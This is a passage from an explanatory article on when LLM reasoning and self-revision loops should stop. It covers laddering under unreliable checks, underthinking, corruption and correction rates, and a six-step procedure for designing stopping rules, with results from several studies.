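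Laddering, or trying low effort first and retrying at high effort if a check rejects the result, can solve fewer tasks than starting with high effort when the check is unreliable. Suppose low effort solves 76% of tasks, and high effort solves 93% of those and half of the rest, or 83% overall. With a perfect check, laddering solves 88%. But if the check wrongly passes three-quarters of the failures, as ChatGPT did when it reviewed its own mathematics, laddering solves only 79%. In this example, laddering does better than high effort only if the check catches at least 56% of the failures, even if it never rejects a correct result. Each correct result it rejects leads to an unnecessary second attempt, which may get the task wrong.

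### Stopping too early and switching too soon

Most of these methods are designed to prevent unnecessary reasoning, but stopping too early can do more harm. In Min and colleagues' comparison, Answer Convergence saved the most tokens but lost more than half of Qwen3's correct answers.

A model can also think too little about each idea while writing a long trace, which researchers call underthinking. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) reports that models switch between ideas frequently in their wrong responses. This may mean that they abandon good ideas, or that they don't understand the problem and try one poor idea after another. To find out which, the researchers checked whether each idea was correct. Most wrong responses contained at least one correct idea, and often the first idea was correct but the model did not complete it.

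*SmartSwitch* (2025) presents similar evidence from a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. It counts an idea as abandoned too soon if the model spent fewer than 100 tokens on it, a rule that also counts bad ideas the model was right to drop. These short attempts were more common on harder MATH-500 problems and in wrong answers. Difficulty could explain both patterns, since harder problems have more dead ends and are more likely to be answered wrongly.

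A correct idea also doesn't guarantee that the model could have completed the solution. *SteadyThought* (2026) uses a stricter definition and counts an idea as promising only if it can lead to the right answer. It compares completing the idea with switching to another from the same point, as the model originally did, and then trains the model to prefer completing it. This comparison is better evidence of underthinking than a count of switches, because both continuations start from the same problem and earlier reasoning.

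A simple token limit is risky when a model underthinks, because the model may reach the limit after many short attempts without finishing any of them. Blocking words like "Wait" could keep the model working on a promising idea, but also on a bad one.

### Designing a stopping rule

The evidence suggests a procedure for anyone building a loop, although no experiment has tested all of its steps together.

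1. Measure c and γ. Grade each answer before and after revision by the same standard, on tasks like those the system will handle. This step has direct support. Reitich estimated the rates for Llama 3.2 revising its arithmetic with Mistral's help, then used them to decide whether to apply the step to new problems. The estimates correctly advised against it at every level of complexity, which avoided a fall in accuracy from 85% to 65%. Measuring a low corruption rate takes many examples. If a model spoils none of 100 right answers, the true rate could still be about 3%, and ruling out a rate above 0.53%, the break-even rate for a model that starts at 95% and corrects a tenth of its mistakes, takes about 570. *The Calibration Floor* adds that an apparent gain may come from the grading software failing to read some of the first answers, so it is worth checking whether revision changed the answer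 or only its format.

2. Keep the earlier answer unless the model or a tool can show a specific error in it. The support for this step is partial. Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, had GPT-4 revise its answers to 440 reasoning tasks while software gave each version an error score, based partly on whether five fresh solutions agreed. If the score got clearly worse, the software restored the earlier version. Accuracy was 79.8% with this safeguard and 77.1% without it, a difference of 12 tasks. The experiment did not require proof of a specific error, and models often diagnose errors that aren't there, so a failed test or a recalculation is better grounds for a change than a written criticism. If another model chooses between versions, their order matters as well. When Reitich shuffled four candidate answers instead of showing the original first, the corruption rate rose from 1.7% to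 8.4% and the correction rate from 26% to 35%.

3. Require new evidence for each further round, such as a test result, a retrieved document or an independent attempt that disagrees. The experiments with outside feedback support this step well, provided that the feedback is accurate. Unlike the "as many as you can" rule that prolongs worry in people, it also gives the loop a reason to end.

4. Detect repetition. Wu and colleagues looked for answers that return to an earlier version, such as 35, 32 and 35 again, but did not test this check separately. The evidence for PUMA's loop rule is more direct. Without it, the saving in tokens fell from 35.6% to 22.6% and accuracy dropped by one point. Between 53% and 68% of the traces it ended were wrong whether or not the model continued, so the rule mainly saves computation on questions that the model can't answer. In such cases, the software could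 decline to answer or pass the question to a person or another system. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) sets one threshold for accepting an answer and another for giving up, and *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) also treats these as separate decisions.

5. Cap the number of rounds. There is good evidence that gains shrink, but not for any universal limit. In *CyberCorrect*, accuracy was 73.4% with a limit of one round, 78.2% with two, 79.8% with three and 79.6% with four. *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026) found that agents had solved about 62% of tasks after one attempt, 70% after two, 75% after three and 79% after five. After the third attempt, they mostly reused earlier plans with small changes. That count could only rise, because it included every task solved on any attempt. The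 best cap also depends on the model. In Li's experiment, DeepSeek corrected 20% of its wrong answers in the first round and then stopped improving, while GPT-3.5 and Claude reached 68% and 61% by the third.

6. Test the finished rule on tasks that played no part in designing it, and test it again when the tasks change. This step has strong support. When Dong, Qin and Shah applied stopping rules to a different task from the one they had adjusted them on, the rules lost more correct answers than the researchers had allowed in 18 of 44 combinations of tasks. Adjusting the rules on the new task brought the losses back under control, so a developer needs some graded examples of each new kind of task.
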